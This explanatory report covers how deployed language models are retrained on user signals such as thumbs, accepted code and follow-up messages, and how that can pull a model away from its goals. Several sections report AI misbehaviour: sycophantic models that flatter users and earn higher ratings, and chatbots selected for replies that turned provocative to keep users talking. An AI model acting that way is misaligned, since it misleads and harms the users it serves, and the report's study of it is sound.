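# Updating deployed language models from user feedback, and the risk of objective mismatch

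## What it means to update a deployed model from its users

A large language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is to follow a given passage. A chatbot produces an answer by picking a token, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. Billions of numbers, called the model's weights, determine the probabilities. Developers usually fix the weights before release, and the public uses the same weights until a new version replaces them.

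Some companies keep training a language model after release, using their customers' behaviour. People press a thumbs-up, accept or delete a suggested line of code, complain, or rephrase a question. Each action is a user signal, and a developer can use many such signals to update the model's weights, then serve the changed model to the same people. The main attraction is that users know what they want from a product better than annotators paid to stand in for them. But a response that users like may still be inaccurate or bad for them, and training on their reactions can then pull the model away from goals its developer set earlier. This gap between what training optimises and what it should serve is called objective mismatch.

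### How a model gets its weights

A language model predicts the next token from the previous ones. Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights until those predictions fit an enormous body of text, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1*. For Grok 4.5, a recent model from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that text was more than ten trillion tokens, according to the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, as they go.

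In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on prompts paired with good responses, written by people or by other models. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from different text. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, early recipes used about 10,000 examples for this stage, while the later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic.

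Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using scores rather than the examples used in fine-tuning. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in a given context. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge a response. The policy then generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this method in 2022, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

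A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without limit can end up far from sensible text. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from a reference version, usually the one it started from. Lambert gives the combined objective, which in simplified notation is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

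Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward model's score, π the current policy and π_ref the reference. The KL term is the average, over responses from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the current policy's probability to the reference's. Suppose only two replies are possible, the reference gives each 50%, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. Raising the better reply to 90% increases the average reward by 0.4 and produces a KL of about 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.037 and the change improves the objective, but with β at 2, the penalty is 0.74 and the change makes the objective worse.

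Standard RLHF also takes its prompts from a fixed dataset, so a response has no effect on the prompt that follows. This simplification doesn't hold for a deployed model, whose responses affect what users type next, how long they stay and whether they return the next day.

### One turn of the update loop

Training a deployed model on its users' reactions turns release and training into a loop. The company serves a checkpoint and logs each context, the response, and what the user did next. Engineers turn the log into a training signal, compute new weights, and test the new checkpoint. If the tests go well, they release it, and users' reactions to it are used in the next cycle. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe one full cycle for Composer, the coding agent of the software company Cursor. The cycle uses billions of tokens of user interaction,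 and a new checkpoint can be released about five hours later.

A developer can turn logged user reactions into a training signal in two ways. The first is to use the reaction itself as the reward. Cursor does this for its autocomplete model, Tab, by rewarding accepted suggestions and penalising rejected ones. This reward exists only for responses that a user saw. The second is to train a reward model to predict reactions from the logs. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using a million chatbot responses labelled by whether the user had left a heart emoji. Their reward model could score responses no user had read, which lets training run for days without new user feedback. However, the language model is then also trained towards any errors in the predicted reactions.

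Testing before release also varies. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety tests, and then a small A/B test. In the A/B test, a random group of users gets the new model, and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

### Three meanings of "online"

Much of the literature calls this kind of training "online", and the word has at least three meanings there.

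Lambert describes ordinary RLHF as an "online optimization" because the policy generates fresh responses during training, although no customer takes part. Data produced by the current version of a model is called on-policy data. It is mathematically preferable because the usual formulas estimate how to improve the policy that produced the samples, and once the weights have changed, the old samples come from a different policy. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain make this point in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* and conclude that Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users quickly, since only then can it observe how people react to that checkpoint's suggestions.

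In their title, though, "online" mainly refers to the live users, whose data can include responses that were not freshly sampled from the model being trained. For example, a developer may store a year of conversations, stop collecting, and then train a later model on responses that an older one wrote.

"Online" can also mean that updating never stops, which does not require user feedback either. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a newsletter post from late 2022, describes a project to keep a language model current with the news using timestamped web text and no ratings, though its first version produced a new model only every couple of months. The same post describes a recommendation system from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that reads user actions as they arrive and periodically copies its updated parameters to the servers people are using.

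Real systems combine these properties in different ways. Meta's experiment used signals from live users and fresh samples from the policy, but ran as a single batch. Cursor's two loops have all three properties, if a new checkpoint every few hours counts as continuous.

### Memories, prompts, A/B tests and adapters

In the strict sense, updating a model from user feedback means changing its weights, with the aim of getting better user signals. Several familiar practices meet only one of these two conditions, or neither.

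A chatbot that remembers its users meets neither. Meta's BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot released in 2022, had a module that wrote short notes such as "I have a black cat" to a text store and retrieved them later. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a store kept separate from the model's weights, so one user's notes did not affect anyone else's conversations. Memory can still alter behaviour in unwelcome ways. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made flattery worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

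A model's written notes can also be trained into its weights. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models play two text games without being given the rules and write down what they learned. The models played better with the notes in their prompts, but the improvement levelled off as the notes filled the available space. The researchers then trained the model, without the notes, to match the response probabilities of a frozen copy that had them, and the retrained model outperformed the one reading notes. The method updates weights from deployment experience without ratings or rewards. Because the experiments used games and no live users, they show that the mechanism works but little about how it would perform in products.

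A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. Editing it changes the model's behaviour for all users at once without changing the weights. In April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night as a quick fix, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous model. Prompt edits can also optimise for user signals without any training, for example when a company tests ten prompts and keeps the one that gets the most thumbs-ups.

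The A/B test between finished models is the hardest case to classify, because user ratings help determine which model the public receives but are not used in training. A single choice conveys little information (at most two bits when there are four candidates), but the effect accumulates over repeated choices. If a company builds each new candidate from the previous winner, it is slowly searching for whatever raises the test metric, and the result could come to resemble a model trained on that metric. It seems fair to call this optimisation for user signals by selection, and to distinguish it from training on them.

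A personal adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one user while the shared model stays fixed. If that user's reactions supply the reward, the adapter meets both conditions, but with only one user. Bad feedback then harms mainly the person who gave it, though the adapter could still learn to flatter that user. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are exploring an intermediate option, versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations.

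Developers can also train on user data for purposes other than increasing user approval. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes refusal training on a mix of synthetic data and data from the live product. This training aimed to make Grok refuse harmful requests, a behavior that the people making those requests would be unlikely to reward. So when a company discloses that it trains on conversations, as xAI does for Grok 4.5, that alone does not show whether the training rewards the model for pleasing users.

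### Update schedules, from hours to months

Published update intervals measure different things, so anyone comparing them has to specify what each one measures. For Grok, the only firm dates are for named releases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported version 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported version 4.6 on 12 August. xAI also says it continuously refines Grok 4.5 on new data, but it doesn't give an interval.

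| System | Interval | What the interval covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step | Jackson and colleagues |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours at the fastest | A full turn of the loop, tests included | Jackson and colleagues |
| Meta's Llama experiment | 1 to 2 days | One reinforcement learning run on 256 GPUs, before live testing | Han and colleagues |
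| Grok 4.5 to 4.6 | 5 weeks | Time between named releases | Axios, SiliconANGLE |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About 10 weeks on average | Five major updates in roughly a year | OpenAI |

A model updated every five hours would go through about 1,750 updates a year, compared with OpenAI's five. Frequent updates keep the data close to on-policy and let engineers see mistakes early, but they leave less time for judgement. OpenAI's expert testers spend long sessions with each candidate, which nobody can do several times a day, so a fast loop has to rely on automated tests. Slow effects are also hard to measure between updates. Meta's researchers measured whether users stayed with the product by checking for activity 8 to 14 days after a person's first day. A five-hour loop would have replaced the checkpoint dozens of times before that result was available.

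### History: from BlenderBot to the present

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website open to adults in the United States. The model had 175 billion parameters (weights), and users could mark any message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a short menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "rude". The paper's title describes an agent that "continually learns", but according to a footnote on the term, training would happen in successive large batches and "the model is not updated online". Late that year, Interconnects wrote that it still could not tell whether Meta had started updating the model.

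*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, June 2023) describes the retraining, which drew on a deployment that had yielded 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. About 30% of the conversations analysed were adversarial or toxic. In trials on a smaller version of the model, adding the logged conversations to the training data helped little, and training on the users' own messages made the model worse. Training directly on the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant gain either. The model improved when a reward model, built from the ratings, crowdworkers' judgements and safety data, was used to label every logged response as good or bad. A second round, in which the reward model labelled new responses from the improved model, raised performance further. The full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, gave good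 responses 94.4% of the time, against 85.3% for the original.

ChatGPT had meanwhile made RLHF famous, in a form that relied on paid annotators. In 2025, companies began including user reactions in the reward for much larger products. OpenAI added thumbs data to the training of its April update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew days later, and Meta tested its models trained on heart reactions on live traffic. In September, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Cursor released a Tab model trained on accepted and rejected suggestions, and it later applied a similar method to Composer. The company behind Grok, now called SpaceXAI, has since bought Cursor. It made Grok 4.6 by further training the Grok 4.5 checkpoint, and xAI discloses that the training data included anonymised records of how Cursor's users work.

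## What ratings, acceptances and replies tell a developer

User feedback is explicit when the user means to give a judgement, such as a thumbs-up, and implicit when the developer infers one from behaviour, such as keeping a line of code or asking the same question twice. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but it is scarce and comes from a self-selected group of users. Implicit feedback covers far more of what a product does, but each action has several possible explanations, and the developer has to choose one before training can start.

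### Thumbs, hearts and stars

Users rate individual responses with a thumbs up or down, a heart (the signal Meta used) or a number of stars, and the developer infers from the rating whether the response was good or bad. Most responses get no rating. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) reports that BlenderBot 3's deployment produced 3.1 million chatbot messages, about 20 for every piece of feedback.

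The ratings users do give can be lopsided. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, and in 2023 the app asked for a rating on 5% of responses. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars and under 2% were a single star, so a top rating did little to distinguish one response from another. Most of the usable information was in the rare low ratings. The company's researchers trained reward models to predict ratings and used them to choose among candidate replies. Predicting whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while predicting four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

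Users can also sincerely give a thumbs-up to a conversation that leaves them worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs data for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and finds that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the distortion seems to have actually happened, ratings were above average when users had taken on false beliefs, but well below average when it affected their value judgements or actions. One plausible reason is that people can notice and regret what they did, but don't know when a belief they hold is false.

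### Accepted code and surviving edits

Accepted suggestions are much more plentiful than ratings. An autocomplete tool shows a line of code, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. The tool's developer sees the press within seconds and infers that the line was useful. Cursor rewards its autocomplete model for such presses, and GitHub has tracked an acceptance rate for its assistant, Copilot.

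Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested how carefully people consider code suggestions before pressing Tab to accept them. They built an autocomplete tool called Clover and gave it to students in a first-year programming course at Temple University, who had an hour to solve one standard problem. Clover occasionally suggested a line that worked against what the student was doing, such as `count--` (subtract one) where the program needed `count++` (add one). The students didn't know about these planted lines, and accepting one without editing it counted as failing an attention check. Across the 55 students in the analysis, those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also failed a larger share of checks. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

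Part of that correlation is built in, because failing a check means accepting a suggestion, so a student who accepts everything will fail every check. But the developer faces the same difficulty, because the log records the same event whether or not the programmer has read the line. Students averaged 17 untouched Tab acceptances each, with a standard deviation of 31, so a few students must have supplied much of the total. A developer who counts every press equally gives the most influence over the reward to the people who accept most often, and they may well be the people who check least.

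Clover is less informative about whether students who accept more suggestions do better work. A student's Tab acceptance rate barely correlated with the number of tests their program passed (−0.10). However, 22 students passed all 26 tests, and the class average implies that nearly everyone else passed none, so the test scores do little to distinguish one student from another.

A developer can also track what happens to a suggestion after the programmer accepts it. If the programmer keeps the text, the developer infers that it was right, and any edits indicate what was wrong. Clover's students edited a suggestion immediately after accepting it with Tab about as often as they left it alone, and they rarely deleted one outright. A count of Tab presses would treat all of these as successes and miss the 71 times students typed a suggestion out by hand.

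Edits take longer to observe than presses, and Clover recorded only the immediate ones. Later edits may have other causes, since a programmer may delete good code because the plan changed. Code that stays in place is also poor evidence of correctness when nobody notices the mistake, since a student who never spots a planted `count--` will leave it in as they would a correct line.

### Follow-up messages

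Chat users often have nothing to accept, but their next message may comment on the last answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts such messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and supplying the correction, and asking for clarification. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations from two public collections. In WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users had mostly come to evaluate models, 43 of 74 did. From the fifth message onwards, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback.

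These counts make feedback look abundant, but only people who keep talking can give it. Someone who got what they wanted can close the window without replying, and praise was rare. The developer also has to find the feedback in the logs. Human annotators did this fairly well, agreeing on whether a message was praise, complaint or neither with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o-mini, which did the labelling at scale, found only 36% of the feedback in full conversations, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

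A developer who rewards every praised answer will also reward some answers to inappropriate requests. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they saw users congratulating the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In the LMSYS data, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety rules.

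### Conversation length and return visits

A developer can measure conversation length and whether users return for everyone, including people who never rate or complain. The developer infers that people who stay are enjoying themselves or getting something useful. Two experiments from 2023, on models far weaker than today's, tested chatbots that selected their replies on that assumption.

Pang and colleagues used the BlenderBot logs to train classifiers that predicted how the user would respond. One predicted whether the user would reply, another whether the reply would have at least 20 words, and another whether it would be joyful and at least five words long. The chatbot generated 20 candidates for each message, and a classifier picked the one it scored highest. Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with the original chatbot's, and a language model labelled their tone.

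| Predicted user behaviour | Wins minus losses against the original, in percentage points | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Joyful reply of five words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting messages likely to get a reply of any kind made the chatbot more provocative, and people did not like it any better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been goading users into answering one more time. Selecting messages likely to get a joyful reply halved the share of controversial messages, though the researchers warn that this could also steer the chatbot away from serious subjects such as injustice.

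Irvine and colleagues compared conversation length with return visits at Chai. They tracked new users for 30 days, restricting each group to one chatbot. One reward model predicted whether the conversation would continue. Another predicted whether the user would keep a reply rather than press the button to generate a new one. Compared with a chatbot that had no reward model, selecting for continuation lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised 30-day retention by 12.1%. Selecting against retries lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. A reward model that predicted both events together raised retention the most, by 30.3%.

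Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to the text. For example, adding two seconds of delay shortened Chai's conversations by about 6%. When people use an assistant for work, a long conversation may mean that the assistant keeps failing. Most of the late messages that Liu and colleagues labelled were complaints.

Neither team changed its chatbot's weights. Picking the best of a few candidates is fairly mild optimisation, and training on the same signals could push a model further in the same directions.

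### The dispute over learning from replies

A complaint can contain more information than a rating, because it may explain what was wrong. Researchers disagree about how much a developer can do with that information.

Liu and colleagues collected conversations in which users had complained about an answer. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models that had given most of the original answers, wrote replacements, some from the user's request alone and others from the request, the old answer and the complaint. The team then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacements of one type or the other. If complaints contain useful information, training on the second type should give better models.

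Training with users' complaints produced better scores than training without them in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Mistral trained on WildChat conversations scored 6.32 with the complaints and 5.77 without them. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, training with the complaints produced worse scores in all four comparisons. The same Mistral model scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already say clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They also trained the models towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, ignoring the content of the feedback. This barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench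 score.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback improves answers, but that the AI judges researchers use to evaluate them often fail to detect the improvement.

In one of their experiments, Gemini 3 Flash took good answers to 500 hard technical questions and damaged each in four different ways, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step. It also wrote a casual user message explaining how to fix each error. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the damaged answers with and without that message. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the answers without feedback and 95.6% with it. Even a message stating only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, added roughly three percentage points.

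The other experiment used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But there was no known error to check for, so an AI judge decided whether each revision did what the user's message asked, which gives an advantage to a model that has read the message. The judge also agreed poorly with humans, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 real cases, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors. Feedback probably helped, but the size of the gains on real conversations is quite uncertain.

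Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. On real conversations, it chose the revision made without feedback more often for both models. When only the feedback-informed revision had fixed the problem, the judge still chose it only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. With planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%.

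The 55% is stronger evidence than the 34% that judges have a blind spot, because the researchers knew what the error was and the check for repairs agreed well with humans. The 34% may partly reflect mistakes about which revision had fixed the problem. It may also reflect missing information, because a judge that hasn't seen the complaint can't always know what that user wanted. Liu and colleagues found a similar result with a reward model as the judge. It scored the complaint-informed answer above the one written from scratch 19% of the time when it saw only the original request, and 48% when it also saw the complaint.

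The blind spot may arise because models seem to be worse at judging errors they can't correct on their own, which are also the errors where a user's message is most valuable. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions of the damaged answers, it chose the repaired one 88% of the time for errors it had been able to fix unaided, but 72% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix.

None of this shows that training on replies works, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues changed no weights. In their experiments, a model reads a complaint and repairs the answer it refers to. Training has to improve the first answer given to later users, who haven't complained and may want something different. Training on a correction to a date in one essay may not improve the dates in other essays, and thousands of complaints can push the weights in conflicting directions.

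Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training too, but of the two groups, only Liu and colleagues tested this, using small models and conversations with systems from around 2023. Newer algorithms designed to learn from replies provide a more direct test. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and its biases may have hidden some of the benefit, but they can't be the whole explanation because its scores did improve on MT-Bench.

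### Complaints that apply to one person

Some complaints shouldn't change a shared model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The assistant should follow that instruction in the conversation. But if a developer trained the model to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, other users who asked for a pasta recipe would get a vegan one too.

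The team therefore had Gemini 3 Flash filter the real complaints before using them. For each one, the model judged whether acting on it would improve the answer for another user with the same question. The team told it to keep complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing essentials, and to reject matters of taste and personal circumstances. It kept 47.9% of the cases. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the decisions, agreed with 86% and disagreed with 7%, and lacked the expertise to assess the rest.

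By this standard, more than half of the complaints were poor material for training a model that everyone shares. However, a filter that considers one message at a time also discards useful evidence. A single request for a shorter answer reflects one person's taste, but if most users make that request, the default answer is too long.

### Higher ratings for flattering answers

Filtering complaints doesn't help when users are pleased with a bad answer. This can happen often when a model is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and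 read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot was GPT-4o with one of two system prompts. One told it to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other told it to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

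After the live chat, people whose chatbot had sided with them rated themselves about 25% more in the right than people whose chatbot had disagreed. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher, and after the live chat they rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions. A developer who looked at ratings or return visits would conclude that the sycophantic version was the better product.

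Users couldn't easily correct for the flattery, because they didn't recognise it. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other one. One reason, according to an account from Stanford (2026), where most of the researchers work, is that AI models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead supported them in neutral, academic language. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years. The model answered that the behaviour seemed to come "from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

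The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them. This hardly matters to a developer training on ratings, since people rate agreement higher than disagreement either way. The more important limitations are that participants only reported an intention to return, and that nobody could establish who was at fault in the live-chat conflicts, so some people who became more convinced they were right may have been right.

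In the live chats, the gap in quality ratings was modest, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. But a reward model trained on many such ratings can learn a small average preference, and a policy trained against that reward model will then drift towards agreement unless another part of the objective prevents this.

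## Training on ratings and accepted suggestions

The training code receives a user's reaction as a number, perhaps 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. It uses that number to make small changes to billions of weights, although the user never said which words were good or what a better response would have been.

### From one number to new weights

The most direct method is the policy gradient. Write θ for the model's weights and J(θ) for the average reward its responses earn. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the change to the weights that raises J fastest, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, give the standard formula:

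∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)], with y sampled from π_θ

Here x is the context, y is a response the model has produced, R is the reward, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to y in that context. The term ∇log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. Each update moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward, or in the opposite direction if the reward is negative.

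Negative rewards are a large part of the appeal of reinforcement learning. A developer could instead fine-tune on the suggestions users accepted, which amounts to a reward of 1 for those and 0 for everything else. When GitHub trained models to suggest code edits, it found that fine-tuning could teach a model what a good suggestion looks like but not explicitly what makes one bad.

The estimate is unbiased only for on-policy data, because the E in the formula is an average over responses from the current policy, weighted by how often that policy produces them. Suppose a model gives reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, and users like both equally, so each earns a reward of 1. One adjustable number controls the balance between them. Each sampled A raises that number by 0.2, and each sampled B lowers it by 0.8. On-policy, the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, as it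 should be. Now suppose the log came from an older version that gave each reply half the time. The average change becomes 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, so training makes A rarer even though users like both replies equally.

Developers routinely subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. With on-policy data, this leaves the average update unchanged and reduces the noise in individual updates. It would also remove the bias in the example above, since both replies would then score zero, but not in general.

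### Using stale data anyway

The usual correction for old data is importance sampling, which weights each example by the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which brings the average push back to zero.

For long responses the correction becomes unstable, because the weight is a product over tokens. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 2% more likely, the answer's weight is about 52. Huang and colleagues measure this instability with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's weight. A batch of 100 answers in which one has a weight of 52 and the rest have a weight of 1 carries about as much information as eight equally weighted answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using answers up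 to ten updates old and capping the largest weights, but the effective sample size still collapsed. The policy then moved abruptly away from the one that had written the answers, and accuracy fell sharply.

Stale data is still usable within limits. Huang and colleagues kept training stable by taking smaller steps when the effective sample size fell and choosing a baseline suited to old data. On a long task with tools, their method matched the accuracy of fully on-policy training in about 42 hours instead of 105. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) defends dropping importance weights altogether and notes that large-scale training of reasoning models already relies on samples from older policies. But *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that average accuracy fell for all three algorithms it tested when the number of updates per batch of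 responses rose from 4 to 16.

The plain policy gradient formula needs samples from the policy being trained, but corrected versions can use samples from a slightly older one. Cursor's engineers therefore overstate this slightly when they write that the policy gradient "only works" with samples from the current policy. Users' reactions are noisier than the marked mathematics answers in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so training on them probably tolerates out-of-date samples less well.

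### The reward behind Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab, an autocomplete model for programmers, is the clearest public example of using policy gradients to train a model on live users' responses. The model runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day, and each time it either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing.

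If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 0.2 the expected reward is −0.05, so the model does better by staying silent. At p = 0.4 it is +0.15, so the suggestion is worth showing. The break-even point is 25%, but a developer can set it to any threshold t by giving accepted suggestions a reward of 1 − t and rejected ones −t. Choosing 25% means treating a rejected suggestion as one third as bad as an accepted one is good. That is a judgement about how much interruptions annoy programmers, which accept and reject data cannot settle.

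The model isn't given p. Suggestions that users usually reject earn negative rewards on average, so training makes them less likely and makes showing nothing more likely in those contexts. Cursor preferred this to the older approach of putting a separate filter in front of the model. Parth Thakkar's 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot found such a filter, a small statistical model with 11 inputs that blocked any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

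This training used a new checkpoint every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

Those two figures nearly cancel out. If they describe the same amount of programming, the number of accepted suggestions changed by a factor of 0.79 × 1.28, or about 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before with noticeably fewer interruptions. That helps people who are trying to concentrate, but we would also expect it from a model that had learned when not to make a suggestion and had not become better at writing code.

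### Why a higher accept rate need not mean better code

Other companies have raised accept rates without changing the model that writes the code. JetBrains, which makes programming editors, tested a classifier that hides suggestions the user seems unlikely to want (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*). In randomised tests, the accept rate rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of all code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. With only 62 to 151 users in each group, those falls were not statistically significant, but they agree with the team's offline results, and hiding suggestions would probably remove some that users would have accepted.

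The timing of suggestions matters too. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that one product cut model calls per accepted suggestion from 20.4 to 5.4 by delaying suggestions and then adapting the delay to users' reactions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing reduced dismissals per user by 22% with the same checkpoint.

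Developers may also abandon a suggestion soon after accepting it. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed pieces of accepted code from 1,141 developers. The developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. The simplified Tab reward would still give each abandoned suggestion the full 0.75. The percentages may not hold for all accepted code, since the dataset covers only completions whose later history the researchers could trace.

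GitHub changed Copilot's target for a related reason. It had originally optimised for the highest acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters remain in the code after 30 seconds and 5 minutes. Some of the deletions that Liang and colleagues counted would happen too late for either check to detect.

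### Learning from a thumbs-up without a pair

Users of chat products usually rate a single answer, for example by liking an essay or disliking a recipe, without seeing an alternative. These ratings can't be used for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), one of the most popular ways to train on preferences, because DPO needs two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred.

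DPO needs pairs because of a step in its derivation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. They rearrange its best solution so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too many to compute. But it has the same value for all responses to one prompt, so it disappears when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains gives a loss (a quantity that training reduces) with no separate reward model:

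L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])]

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, with the largest updates coming from pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. If the two answers respond to different prompts, such as one asking for an essay and one asking for a recipe, their Z terms differ and do not cancel.

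Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for single ratings. The name comes from two psychologists who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point. KTO likewise compares each response with a reference point instead of with a rival answer:

L_KTO = E[λ_y − v(x, y)]

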